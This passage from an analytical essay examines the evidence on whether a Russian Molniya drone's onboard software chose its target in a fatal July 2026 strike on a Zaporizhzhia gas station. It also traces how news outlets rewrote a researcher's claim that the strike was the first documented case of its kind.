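Col. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "Machines are making decisions to strike." He and Kushnikov could be describing the same sequence, although Kushnikov's "preprogrammed tool" sounds like the opposite view. Minaiev is talking about the search near the station, and Kushnikov about everything people had decided before the launch.

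### Whether it had picked a tank

The published accounts do not establish that the drone had selected a particular tank before it crashed. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that the drone targeted propane tanks and then hit the wall, which implies that it chose its target before crashing. Kramer is less definite. He first writes that the drone crashed while trying to navigate to the gas station, and a few paragraphs later that it chose its exact target, "most likely propane tanks", once it got close.

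"Most likely" suggests that the investigators inferred the target from what the drone had been trained to recognise. That is a reasonable guess, but the terrain images and the code were on the computer before take-off, so they show only what the drone could do on any flight. To establish what happened in the last seconds of this one, investigators would need saved camera frames or a log of what the software detected, and none of the accounts mentions either.

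So at least three explanations are possible. The drone may have hit the wall while still following its terrain images, before it had found any target. It may have recognised a tank and crashed on the way to it. Or it may have mistaken something else for a tank, perhaps something on or beside the building, and flown at it.

The drone's collision with a wall is weak evidence for the first version. A camera can see a tank only if nothing solid stands between them, so a drone flying straight at a tank in view should not normally hit a building. But a small fixed-wing aircraft cannot turn sharply, and it might have clipped a wall while turning towards a tank it had just detected. Wind could also have contributed.

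The difference matters greatly to the claim that a machine chose its own target and killed civilians. In the first version, the drone was able to select a target but had not yet done so, and three people died because it navigated badly, as they could have if a missile had used a faulty map. In the second and third, software selected an object and people died because the drone flew towards it.

### What the label leaves out

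Kramer's account gives two facts about this strike that the phrase "autonomous killing of civilians" obscures. The phrase suggests that a machine looked at people and decided to kill them.

People, not the software, chose the civilian site. Operators sent an armed drone to a city gas station on a working day, and its designers had trained it to look for the propane. Anyone could foresee that customers and staff might be there. In July the coverage still blamed people. Лютіков's article about Bubynets said that the enemy deliberately attacks the civilian population. By late August the headlines were about AI, and the coverage mostly no longer mentioned the person who had entered the gas station into the drone's computer. Whether that person committed a crime is a separate question.

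If the software had selected another tank or a pump a few metres away, the people at the station would have been in much the same danger. In this attack, humans chose the station, and that decision exposed the people there.

Second, the Molniya was seeking an object and missed it. Nothing in the accounts suggests that it was looking for people. As far as anyone knows, it did not mistake Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy for soldiers, which is the kind of error that critics of these weapons often fear.

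That is hardly reassuring, because software that has learned only to find tanks will not aim at a person but will not call off an attack because someone is there either. It would treat a family beside the pumps as part of the background. A pilot with a video feed could have seen them and broken off, although a pilot under orders to burn a gas station might well have carried on. That pilot would probably also have flown around the building to hit a propane tank, and the explosion might have killed more people than the shrapnel did.

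## The evidence that no human was steering

Ukrainian investigators believe that nobody was watching through the drone's camera. The New York Times published their evidence on 24 August 2026, and Meduza summarised it. They found that the drones carried video cameras and Jetson Orin computers but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the group of about six that included the fatal drone transmitted no radio signals. The computer they examined had no encryption, so they could open the images of the terrain stored on it. They also read code that, they said, shows which kinds of object the drone's developers had trained it to attack.

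These findings do not all come from the same drone, and outsiders have checked only a few of them.

### Who saw what

Some of the AI-equipped drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the wreckage of two, and the reporters photographed the module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the Times's photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, according to The Insider. The identification of the computer in those two drones therefore does not depend on Ukrainian claims, although Ukrainian officials chose which wreckage the reporters saw.

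Nvidia also told the Times that it does not sell the modules in Russia, that third-party resellers offer them widely, and that it cannot trace each one after the sale. It had given a similar answer earlier in August about a module in a Russian missile. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* quotes the company as saying, "Pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels." These statements explain how the part could have reached Russia, but Nvidia could not have learned from photographs what software was on it.

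The other findings come from Ukrainian officials and investigators. They say they examined the wreckage of the fatal drone, read the files and code, and detected no transmissions from the group. They infer that software chose the target on 6 July. The Norwegian news agency NTB worded this inference cautiously, writing in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) that the Ukrainians believe they can prove that Russia lets AI make the final choice of target.

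Press reports leave it unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza refers to the computer "in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which suggests the fatal one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions modules from "this attack and from intact test drones", and "this attack" could include any of the six drones. The Insider mentions computers in the wreckage of other drones and then data on "the module", without specifying which drone it was in. A memory chip can survive the explosion of a small warhead, so the code may well have come from the fatal drone. If it came from another, it is evidence about the fatal drone only if the Russians had loaded the same software on both. That is likely in ordinary use but less likely in a test, when developers often try several versions.

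### Five explanations for the same wreckage

There are at least five possible explanations for a drone reaching a gas station. The table shows how each Ukrainian finding, if true, bears on each of them.

| Explanation | No antenna | No radio signals | Camera and Jetson Orin | Terrain images | Code with types of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio pilot | Rules it out | Rules it out, unless a phone link went unnoticed | Fits | Fits | Fits |
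| Fibre-optic pilot | Fits | Fits | Fits | Weak evidence against | Fits |
| Flight to fixed coordinates | Fits | Fits | Fits, though a cheaper computer would do | Fits | Strong evidence against |
| Last-mile guidance after a human lock-on | Rules it out | Rules it out, with the same exception | Fits | Fits | Weak evidence against |
| Self-targeting | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Strong evidence for |

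A pilot steering a drone by radio needs video from it, so the drone has to transmit for as long as the pilot is steering. Ukrainian air defence officials detected no transmissions from the group. This evidence is valuable because it concerns the fatal flight itself. The wreckage of the fatal drone is weaker evidence about whether it had an antenna, because the explosion might have destroyed one. The drones that came down intact are better evidence about antennas, but none of them was the drone that carried out the fatal strike.

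Radio silence doesn't fully rule out a human operator, because a drone connected to the mobile-phone network would be hard to pick out among all the phones in a large city, and early V2Us used such a connection. But a phone modem needs an antenna too, and anyone who opened an intact drone should have found the modem.

Russia can steer some Molniyas by radio far from the front, so the possibility of a human pilot deserved checking. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who had followed the V2U, wrote that the Russians had begun to control Molniyas through long-range Gerbera drones. Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) mentions his statement. A Gerbera can extend a pilot's reach, but the Molniya still needs an antenna to receive the commands.

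A human pilot using a fibre-optic cable is harder to rule out than news coverage suggests. A drone controlled by cable needs no antenna and emits no radio signals, so the absence of both, which news reports stress most, is not evidence against such a pilot. In September 2025, Beskrestnov said Russian forces were finishing tests of Molniyas with fibre-optic cables, according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said the cable reduced the drone's warhead and range, and estimated that it could reach up to 20 kilometres. Zaporizhzhia is close enough to the front that distance alone may not rule this out.

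A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable carries a large spool and leaves kilometres of glass fibre behind it, and none of the accounts mentions either. Its pilot would also have little use for stored images of the terrain, because the cable delivers a clear picture that jamming cannot affect. A cable is therefore unlikely, and the investigators could rule it out by stating that they had looked for a spool and found none.

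Last-mile guidance fails as an explanation for much the same reason as a pilot steering by radio, because a person has to lock on to the target using video sent from the drone. In October 2025, Kohanets reported in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Beskrestnov had identified this feature on Molniyas from footage the Ukrainians could intercept only because the drones were transmitting it. *"Molniya" with AI* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, dismissed the AI in the drones of that time as a video tracker with a marketing label.

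A Russian drone operator with the call sign Artist described a newer version in May 2026, the month the tests over Zaporizhzhia reportedly began. He said the Molniya-2 could fly itself to within 500 metres of its destination and then destroy the target even if communication failed. He recommended the feature for beginners, who struggle with the dive. www1.ru's *"Molniya-2" drones, invulnerable to electronic warfare, have received a new combat function* (2026), which quotes him, does not make clear who picks the target. His description implies that the drone normally has a communication link, whereas the July drones reportedly had none.

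### Fixed coordinates

The remaining possibilities are that the drone selected its own target or that it flew to a point someone had entered before launch. Neither requires a radio link, so the missing antennas don't show which happened. The radio silence and the camera don't show this either.

The terrain images do not show that the drone chose its own target either. Missiles navigated by comparing the ground with stored pictures long before weapons used neural networks, and a person still chooses where these missiles strike. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology site AIN, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated this way in the 1980s. The Russian Kh-101 missile does the same with a processor running at about 25 megahertz, in a unit that weighs some 20 kilograms.

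If a Russian officer had taken the position of one propane tank from a satellite photograph and sent a Molniya to it, the wreckage would look exactly as the Ukrainians describe, apart from the code. The crash into a wall would also fit, since a route planned from overhead pictures can easily run too low past an apartment building.

The point of impact is a poor guide to what a drone was aiming at. The Institute for the Study of War described footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

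### What the Nvidia module adds

The Jetson Orin gets most of the headlines, partly because Nvidia is famous. On its own it proves rather little.

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (HUR) announced on 12 August that it had found the same kind of module in the S-71M Monochrome, an air-launched cruise missile. Its *War&Sanctions* (2026) states only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile. The same caution is warranted for the module in a Molniya.

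The module is also found in drones that a person can fly, so its presence alone doesn't show whether a drone had a pilot. According to United24 Media, a Shahed shot down in 2025 contained a Jetson Orin and a radio modem that let Russian operators control it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away. That same year, a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, said a Shahed variant with a Jetson Orin "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

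Still, whoever put a Jetson Orin in such a cheap drone, at an extra cost of several hundred dollars, probably wanted the drone to do more than navigate. According to the Molfar and AIN study, navigating by camera needs only a board about as powerful as a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobby computer the size of a credit card. Russia already has such a unit, called Susanin, and uses it on Molniyas among other weapons. Following a target that a person has marked takes about the same computing power. A Jetson Orin can also detect possible targets and sort them into classes.

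Engineers do not always choose the cheapest part that would work, though. Beskrestnov thought the equipment in the new Molniyas looked very similar to the V2U's. If the Russians moved a working kit from the V2U to the Molniya, the module would be on board regardless of what a particular flight required.

Bondar, the CSIS researcher who called the strike a documented first, gives the module more weight. According to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), she described it as "the best proof" that Russia is actively testing autonomous targeting. That seems a fair judgment about a Russian programme, but it does not settle whether software chose the target in the July strike.

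### The code

The case for self-targeting therefore rests mainly on the code, which is also the evidence that outsiders know least about.

"Code" is a loose word for a recognition program, which combines ordinary instructions that a programmer can read with a trained network, a large file of numbers that nobody can interpret by looking at it. In a radio interview on 7 July, Beskrestnov said that these drones usually run YOLOv5, the public object-finding program that Bondar had reported in the V2U. Developers using YOLOv5 normally store the names of the object classes as text alongside the network, so investigators could have found "propane tank" just by opening a file. If the classes were only numbered, they would have had to run test pictures through the network and record its outputs. The published accounts do not specify which method they used.

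The accounts also describe the contents differently. The Insider writes that the code showed "which categories of objects" the system had learned to recognise and attack. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* refers to "target templates", which could mean stored pictures of particular objects. If so, a person would have selected the target, as with the recruitment centres.

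Lenta.ru's summary of a later interview with Beskrestnov has the same ambiguity. According to it, the Russians load the drones with the parameters of the targets they want, "certain buildings and equipment", which could mean specific addresses or types of building. The evidence better supports types for the July drone, since Meduza and Tom's Hardware also describe types of object. But they and The Insider were all summarising the same Times article, so their agreement adds little.

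If the list did contain propane tanks as a category, their inclusion is hard to explain except by self-targeting. A propane tank is too small and too common to be a useful landmark for navigation. Software on a piloted drone might highlight tanks for the pilot, but these drones had no way to show a pilot anything. Developers sometimes run recognition software in the background just to collect data, but these drones could not transmit the data before they exploded.

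A drone without antennas could still have been flying to fixed coordinates, and a list of objects would be compatible with a pilot. Together, the missing antennas and the list make self-targeting by far the most probable design.

Even then, the Russians may have copied the whole software package from another drone and left the attack function switched off on some flights, sending the Molniya to a preset point. To rule that out, investigators would have to find the instructions that turn a detection into a steering command and show that they were active. No published account of the investigation mentions such a check. Investigators could do it fairly simply on a bench, by feeding the module video of a gas station and recording the commands it sends to the controls.

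Nobody outside Ukraine is known to have read the code. Meduza, The Insider and Tom's Hardware mention no foreign laboratory or expert who did. The Times reporters saw modules, Nvidia saw photographs, and Bondar commented from outside. Vadym Kushnikov, the academic who called the drone a "preprogrammed tool", is based in Kharkiv, Ukraine.

### Drones found before 6 July

The best reason to trust the investigators is that Ukrainians were describing these drones before anyone had died at the gas station.

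On 1 July Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence minister, announced that a Molniya without a control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. The drone contained only a camera and a computer, according to InternetUA's *"Це поганий знак"* (2026). He called this a bad sign because he had seen the same arrangement in the V2U, and asked people to report similar finds. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had suggested that Nvidia made the computer before the company confirmed it from the Times photographs.

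Two days later Beskrestnov published a picture of the drone and wrote that Russia had begun using it on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Zakharchenko (2026) reported this in English the same day in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*. According to Костенко, Beskrestnov also warned that drone detectors no longer helped. Detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, so the warning only makes sense if these drones send none. Ukrainians near the front rely on detectors to know when to take cover, so Beskrestnov would have had a strong reason not to mislead them.

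He repeated the description the day after the strike. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he said the drones had no antennas, control channels or satellite navigation, and could find and attack the target they needed. He named Zaporizhzhia and the Dnipro hydroelectric station as places under attack. The article does not connect the drones with the three deaths.

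Beskrestnov was not the only source. sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) cites police and three military units that helped shoot down such drones near Zaporizhzhia in late June. They said the Russians typically launched up to ten, at various times of day, which is consistent with a group of about six. Based on preliminary information, they attributed the drones to Russia's 50th unmanned systems brigade, Varyag. The article prominently features interceptors made by the Ukrainian company General Cherry and reads in part like an advertisement for them, but the company could have advertised them just as well against Molniyas without AI.

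These reports make it very unlikely that investigators invented an antenna-free drone in August to explain three deaths in July, but they are less useful for identifying the drone that killed. In the NV interview, Beskrestnov said that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month, apparently counting every version. The great majority presumably had pilots, so if we knew only that a Molniya had hit the wall, a piloted one would be more likely. The evidence that this one had no pilot therefore depends heavily on whether the radio silence and the missing antenna can be tied to the fatal drone.

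### What Ukraine has kept back

Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. Ukraine does not seem to have released a forensic report, the module's files, or recordings from the equipment that detected no radio signals. Some of this secrecy has a military purpose. Publishing a list of what the software recognises would help Ukrainians disguise their propane tanks, but it would also tell the Russians what Ukraine had learned, and they would encrypt the next version.

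Ukraine is also a party to the war and has reasons to publicise this drone. HUR announced the find in the S-71M through War&Sanctions, a portal that catalogues foreign parts in Russian weapons. Kyiv wants its allies to stop the supply of such parts, and its case is much stronger when it can point to a student's death and an American computer.

Other features of the account suggest that it is honest. Officials are unlikely to have wanted to tell the residents of a city that jammers do not work against a new weapon. The investigators attributed only the last choice to the software and said that the drone missed, whereas propagandists would probably have invented a more capable weapon.

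### Russian coverage and later reports

Russian media covered the story of the autonomous Molniya without disputing it. *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), published on 1 July by Life.ru, which receives money from the Russian government, presents the drone without an antenna as an achievement of Russia's arms industry. Lenta.ru reported in September that Molniyas search for and hit targets autonomously.

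Both outlets took their information from Beskrestnov, so their approving reports repeat a Ukrainian claim and don't independently confirm it, though they look like an admission. The drone operator Artist is an independent Russian source, but he was describing a version that had a link. Life.ru also published its report five days before the strike, so its praise for the drone was not a comment on the deaths.

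Later publications have repeated the finding more often than they have tested it. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in the database that had earlier listed the market attack, calls the strike "one of the first confirmed cases" of its kind. Software wrote the entry's text from press reports. The entry also states that the drone selected and struck the gas station, but according to the Ukrainian account, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall.

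UN human rights monitors record civilian casualties in Ukraine, largely by interviewing witnesses and visiting sites. This can establish who died, where they stood and roughly what exploded, but not whether a drone was flying to a preset point or towards a tank its software had just found. Investigators would need the contents of the module to determine that. Ukraine could give a copy to a foreign laboratory and keep the original.

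## How the strike came to be called a first

Almost all the evidence about the drone came from Ukrainians, but the claim that the strike was a first came from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank. It appears in one sentence of the Times article of 24 August. As Kramer reports it, the use of self-targeting AI at the gas station "would be the first documented case" in which a Russian drone "outfitted with such a system" caused civilian deaths.

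Kramer is paraphrasing Bondar here, so the wording may be Kramer's own. The conditional "would be" is appropriate because the strike is a first only if the Ukrainians are right about the software.

### The limits on Bondar's claim

Four words limit the claim: documented, civilian, deaths and Russian.

The claim depends most on the word "documented". Russia was flying dozens of V2U attack drones a day in the spring of 2025, and few of their attacks are on record. Their software may have killed civilians unnoticed, and the claim does not rule this out. If investigators examined a V2U from 2025 and tied it to a civilian's death, the July strike would no longer be the earliest documented case.

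The word "civilian" excludes the Bakhmut test of 2024, in which ten quadcopters killed a couple of Russian soldiers, according to a Ukrainian supplier. It would also exclude any deaths among Khalifa Haftar's troops in Libya, though no one has shown that a Kargu-2 drone killed any of them.

Bondar's claim covers only deaths, so it excludes the market in Velykyi Burluk, where V2Us reportedly dived at people in May 2025 but nobody is known to have died. Her April report describes that incident, which would have been a counterexample if she had called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented attack on civilians.

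The word "Russian" matters least. It excludes the Bakhmut quadcopters, Ukraine's tests in Crimea, the Turkish drone in Libya and the Israeli swarm over Gaza, but the claim's other limits already do so because nobody has documented a civilian death from autonomous targeting in any of these cases. Bondar may have included the word because she studies Russian drones. A claim about every army would have required her to know what the Israeli swarm did in 2021.

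The words "such a system" also limit the claim to drones with AI that selects targets. This excludes landmines and any drone with last-mile guidance that killed a civilian after a pilot had marked the target.

### How the wording changed

Other outlets rewrote Bondar's sentence within hours. Some versions are accurate if the Ukrainian findings are correct. Others are too broad, because a known case contradicts them or because nobody could know that they are true. A few are too unclear to judge.

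Tom's Hardware kept all four limits. Its headline of 25 August called the strike the "first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone" with fully autonomous targeting. The evidence supports that version, although the article replaced Kramer's "would be" with the more definite "it's".

The Insider kept the same words but moved "documented." Its opening sentence says Ukraine "has documented the first-ever civilian deaths" from such a drone. In Bondar's claim, "documented" limits which deaths count, but here it describes what the Ukrainians did, which leaves "first-ever" without a limit. Readers could take the sentence to mean the first deaths that anyone has documented, which is supported, or the first that ever happened, which nobody can know. The writer probably meant the first documented deaths, because the article later reports Bondar's claim accurately and adds that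 earlier Russian tests had produced no reported deaths.

The Israeli news site Walla dropped the word "documented". In the headline of *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026), it said that an autonomous Russian drone had killed civilians in Ukraine for the first time in the war. That claim is too broad, because with so many V2U flights unaccounted for, neither Walla nor Ukrainian intelligence could know that none of them had killed a civilian.

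Ruberry, writing for Semafor on the evening of 24 August, dropped "civilian" as well. Ruberry attributes to "experts" the view that Russia had for the first time killed people "without a human in the loop", although Kramer attributes the claim to Bondar alone. This version is very probably false, because it includes soldiers and V2Us had been attacking the Ukrainian army for more than a year. Read literally, it also includes Russian landmines, which have killed Ukrainians throughout the war without anyone approving each explosion. Ruberry kept "Russian", perhaps because Semafor had already written that Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024.

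The OECD incident database calls the strike "one of the first confirmed cases" of lethal AI use in war without real-time human oversight. It is unclear what would make that claim false, because the entry does not give the number of earlier cases or specify who has to confirm one. The database had used "confirmed" loosely before. Its earlier entry, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), calls the Bakhmut test the "first confirmed instance" of AI causing deaths in combat, based only on the word of one man who sells drones.

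In the Ukrainian technology press, Костенко also uses "one of the first" to describe civilian deaths from a fully autonomous AI weapon. CNN Brasil's subheading was far too broad, but its text called the strike one of the first documented cases of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians.

An Italian headline is furthest from Bondar's claim. Zazoom's *Ucraina i primi umani uccisi da un drone comandato dall’IA* (2026), which carries a story from La Repubblica, calls the dead the first humans killed by a drone under AI command. That is false if the Bakhmut account is true. Zazoom's summary also describes a military robot opening fire on people, but nothing like this appears in the Ukrainian account. Kruta's *Drone Guided Fully By AI Kills Three Civilians*, in the American outlet The Daily Wire, kept the civilians but dropped "documented" and "Russian". No known case contradicts that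 version, but it is too broad because it covers every army and every undocumented death.

Gizmodo was more careful, writing that the deaths "could be the first reported instance" in the war of a completely AI-driven system killing civilians. This claim covers the whole war rather than Russia alone, so it includes Ukraine's tests in Crimea, but no one has reported deaths from those, so "first" is supported. However, "completely AI-driven" leaves out the operators who chose the gas station. The headline of Kramer's own article has the same fault, describing the drone as "guided entirely by AI".

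Meduza's summary of the evidence reported the strike without calling it a first. So did Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece by the cybersecurity strategist Matthew Rosenquist, whose argument for international rules did not depend on that claim.

Writers dropped "documented" most readily, probably because it looks like a formality. It describes the records, while "civilian" and "Russian" describe the event. But it is the most important qualifier in the claim, because nobody has a full list of what Russian drones have hit and why.

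### The four cases compared

The table compares the four main cases on the same six questions. The Libyan case comes from a UN panel's report, and the Bakhmut case from the drone supplier Alexander Kokhanovskyy.

| Question | Libya, 2020 | Bakhmut, 2024 | V2U market attack, 2025 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the machine select the target? | Possibly, but nobody has shown it | Yes, by the supplier's account | Possibly; Beskrestnov thought so | The drone was probably built to, but it may have crashed first |
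| Was there a live link? | The drone has one; its use is unknown | No, by the supplier's account | Probably, over the mobile-phone network | Very probably not |
| Did anyone die? | The panel reported no death from this drone | A couple of soldiers, by the supplier's account | No known deaths | Yes, three people |
| Were the dead civilians? | No identified dead | No | No known dead; the people attacked were probably civilians | Yes |
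| Did the machine's choice cause the deaths? | No identified deaths | Yes, if the account is true | No known deaths | Uncertain; operators chose the station and the drone hit a wall |
| Who examined what evidence? | UN experts, partly from confidential sources; no published wreckage analysis | Ukrainians flew over afterwards; no published images | Beskrestnov described it; probably saw some wreckage | Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage and code; reporters saw two other drones |

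Zaporizhzhia has by far the best evidence that people died, that they were civilians, and that someone examined the weapon. But Kokhanovskyy's account of Bakhmut, if true, is clearer evidence that a machine chose its target and that this choice killed someone. The quadcopters were sent to kill whatever they found, and he says they did. In Zaporizhzhia, the Molniya was sent to burn a gas station but hit a wall, and investigators have not shown that it had picked out a tank by then.

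People disagree about which case was first partly because one has the best evidence of deaths and another has the clearest description of an autonomous attack.

### Why commentators treated this case differently

The one reason commentators gave openly for calling the strike a first was the recovered hardware. Bondar pointed to the Nvidia module. Kramer writes that the modules and the missing antennas led air defence commanders to suspect autonomy, and that further investigation confirmed it. There was no similar evidence from Libya or Bakhmut.

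The stated target category was only partly a second reason for calling the strike a first. Katola's headline and the subheading in Tom's Hardware both stress that investigators could read the code describing what the drone was looking for. The two writers offer this as evidence that the drone was autonomous, not as a reason to call the strike a first. But it makes the claim much easier to picture and test, because an independent laboratory could check the module for "propane tanks". By contrast, Kokhanovskyy spoke of killing "everything", and no one outside Russia seems to know what the V2Us at the market were trained to find.

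The other reasons are inferences from how the coverage developed, since the commentators did not give them.

Naming the victims probably helped the strike come to be called a first. Kramer's article begins with Tetiana Bubynets running for her life, and most later accounts give her name. A victim's name and age can establish that someone died and that the person was a civilian, neither of which the Libyan claim had established, but they don't show that software chose the target. Ukrainian outlets had named Bubynets on 7 July, and nobody called her death a first until the Times connected it with AI.

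An outside expert probably helped too. In June the claim about Bakhmut had depended on a man who sold drones and wanted looser rules for them. In August, editors could attribute the "first" to Bondar, a researcher at a Washington institution who had published a long study of Russian drones four months earlier. She was well placed to know whether there had been earlier cases, but she is not known to have examined this drone, so she was less able to say what it had done.

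The newspaper's reach seems the most likely explanation for the timing. The day after the strike, Beskrestnov described drones over Zaporizhzhia that had no antennas and found their own targets, but news of an autonomous killing did not spread. After 24 August it reached readers in Portuguese, Italian and Hebrew within about a day, usually with the Times as the source. But reach alone doesn't explain the spread, because the Times had also covered the Libyan story in 2021 and that claim faded. This time, its reporters had handled wreckage of the same type of drone.

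It may also have mattered that the drone was Russian. The side that holds the evidence largely decides which cases outsiders can document. Ukrainian officials had good reason to show reporters a Russian weapon that had killed a student, but little reason to produce evidence of a test in which their own side appears to have broken its own rules. In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that he was "horrified" by reports of the three deaths. The account of that speech in Global Issues' *AI* (2026) adds only one short sentence on Ukraine's tests. Türk had a sound reason to put dead civilians first, so the imbalance is weak evidence of a double standard.

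### Bondar's own report from April

The most awkward objection to Bondar's claim comes from Bondar's own April report, whose summary mentions "civilian casualties" from the V2U. If those casualties included deaths, the three deaths at a gas station in July were not the first.

There are three ways to reconcile the two statements, and they are not equally good.

The simplest reading is that "casualties" meant wounded people, since the report describes no deaths from the V2U. Both statements would then be true, because such drones had already been documented harming civilians, and the July strike was the first documented case of one killing them.

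Alternatively, Bondar may have believed in April that civilians had died but lacked the evidence to count their deaths as documented. This fits less well with how the report uses "documented". Bondar introduces the market attack under the phrase "Documented combat incidents", citing a Ukrainian news site and a YouTube video. By that standard, a similar report of a death should have been enough to document it. The explanation works only if Bondar applied a stricter standard in August. That would be understandable once investigators had read a drone's code, but nothing in the Times article indicates that it happened.

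The third possibility is that the V2Us at the market do not count as drones with "such a system". The report gives some support for this, because those drones probably still had phone modems, which Bondar took as a sign that they relied at least partly on an operator. But the report also presents the attack as evidence of "autonomous target selection", a description Bondar would have to withdraw to use this defence.

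The first explanation is probably right, and it removes the contradiction. It is still unclear whether Bondar knew of specific wounded civilians or assumed that an attack on a crowd must have hurt somebody. She could settle this by naming the casualties she meant.

### Earlier killings by autonomous weapons

Others object that weapons had been choosing their own targets long before 2026. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote that loitering munitions have done so "for a long time" and gave the example of anti-tank weapons that climb after release from an aircraft. One forum comment is weak evidence, but specialists had made the same argument about Libya in 2021, and the Harpy and sensor-fused munitions support it.

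The objection is right about the weapons, and it refutes La Repubblica's headline and probably Ruberry's wording, but not Bondar's claim. None of these examples involves both a Russian drone with self-targeting AI and a documented civilian death, and nobody seems to have offered one that does.

Bakhmut is a more serious competing candidate for the first autonomous killing. In June, Tom's Hardware followed New Scientist in calling it a first, writing of the "first autonomous killings of humans". Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, called it the "first confirmed death" from a fully autonomous weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) called it the most concrete confirmation yet, "if true".

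Some writers kept to this view after the Times article. In November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) wrote in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that autonomous drones had killed humans near Bakhmut "probably for the first time", and treated Zaporizhzhia as a later incident. The essay refers to a "swarm" and to "at least two" dead. Kokhanovskyy's account mentions ten drones and "a couple of soldiers", but gives no evidence that the drones coordinated.

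The usual reply is that both "first" labels can be correct, because one concerns soldiers and the other civilians. Tom's Hardware used the label about soldiers in June and the one about civilians in August without contradicting itself.

That reply is correct, but the two labels rest on very different standards of evidence, and every case should be held to the same one. If one well-placed man's testimony is enough to call Bakhmut the first killing, then Beskrestnov's should be enough to call the attack on the market in Velykyi Burluk the first autonomous attack on civilians, though not the first deaths. If a case instead needs identified victims, wreckage and code, Bakhmut doesn't qualify. Zaporizhzhia would then be the first documented killing of anyone, soldier or civilian, by a drone with self-targeting AI, at least among the cases known so far, which is a bigger claim than Bondar made.

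Libya now rarely comes up in the argument. In 2021, some outlets presented it as the first autonomous killing, but the accounts of Zaporizhzhia in Meduza, The Insider and Gizmodo do not mention it, and neither does Castellanos-Jankiewicz. Calling Libya the first would still require evidence that someone was killed there by an autonomous weapon.

### "No confirmed use"

One day after the Times article, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, cited experts as saying there had been "no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to directly target humans".

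The experts' statement is compatible with Bondar's claim because of the words "directly target humans". The drone was looking for propane tanks, so even if every Ukrainian finding is correct, it did not target people directly. The statement conflicts more with the claims that quadcopters hunted soldiers at Bakhmut, though that depends on whether those claims count as "confirmed".

Euronews (2026) printed a shorter version, that there had been "no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons". Dropping the last four words is the same carelessness in the opposite direction, because it makes the denial much broader. The shorter version also conflicts with what the Red Cross was telling reporters. Larson reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, said autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield".

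UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* uses milder wording, referring to "unconfirmed reports" that such drones are in use, and PBS wrote that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed it. Neither statement disputes the Ukrainian findings, which an organisation could not confirm or reject without examining the drone's computer. Ukraine documented the strike, but nobody outside Ukraine is known to have confirmed what the software did. "Documented" and "confirmed" should therefore not be used interchangeably, as the OECD database and Костенко in effect do.

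### Whether the drone chose to kill anyone

The remaining objection is to the word "killing". The Molniya was heading for an object and hit a wall on the way, so it can hardly have chosen to kill anybody. Castellanos-Jankiewicz comes close to making this point, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

The objection does not refute Bondar's claim, which is about what the drone caused, not what its software selected as a target. If a pilot had been flying the Molniya and clipped the same building, people would still say that the drone killed three civilians, but they would not infer that the pilot had aimed at them.

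Several headlines suggest that the drone targeted the people it killed. In Katola's headline, the drone chooses its own target and kills three people, so a reader who goes no further will naturally assume that the three people were the target. But Tom's Hardware explains in the text of its article that the drone exploded near people sheltering below the building "rather than striking its chosen target".

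This defence makes the claim less interesting, however. If the drone crashed before its software had found a tank, the strike would be a first only in the sense that the software was on board, since it would have played little or no part in the deaths.

Kramer's sentence refers to "the use of self-targeting AI" in the attack, but the published evidence does not show whether the software was in use when the drone hit the wall or only installed.

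## Who is responsible for the deaths, and the treaty talks of November 2026

The law of war deals mainly with what people decide before a weapon strikes. The Ukrainian account is much clearer about where operators sent the drone than about what its software did near the wall, so the July attack is easier to judge legally than technically.

### When an army may attack a gas station

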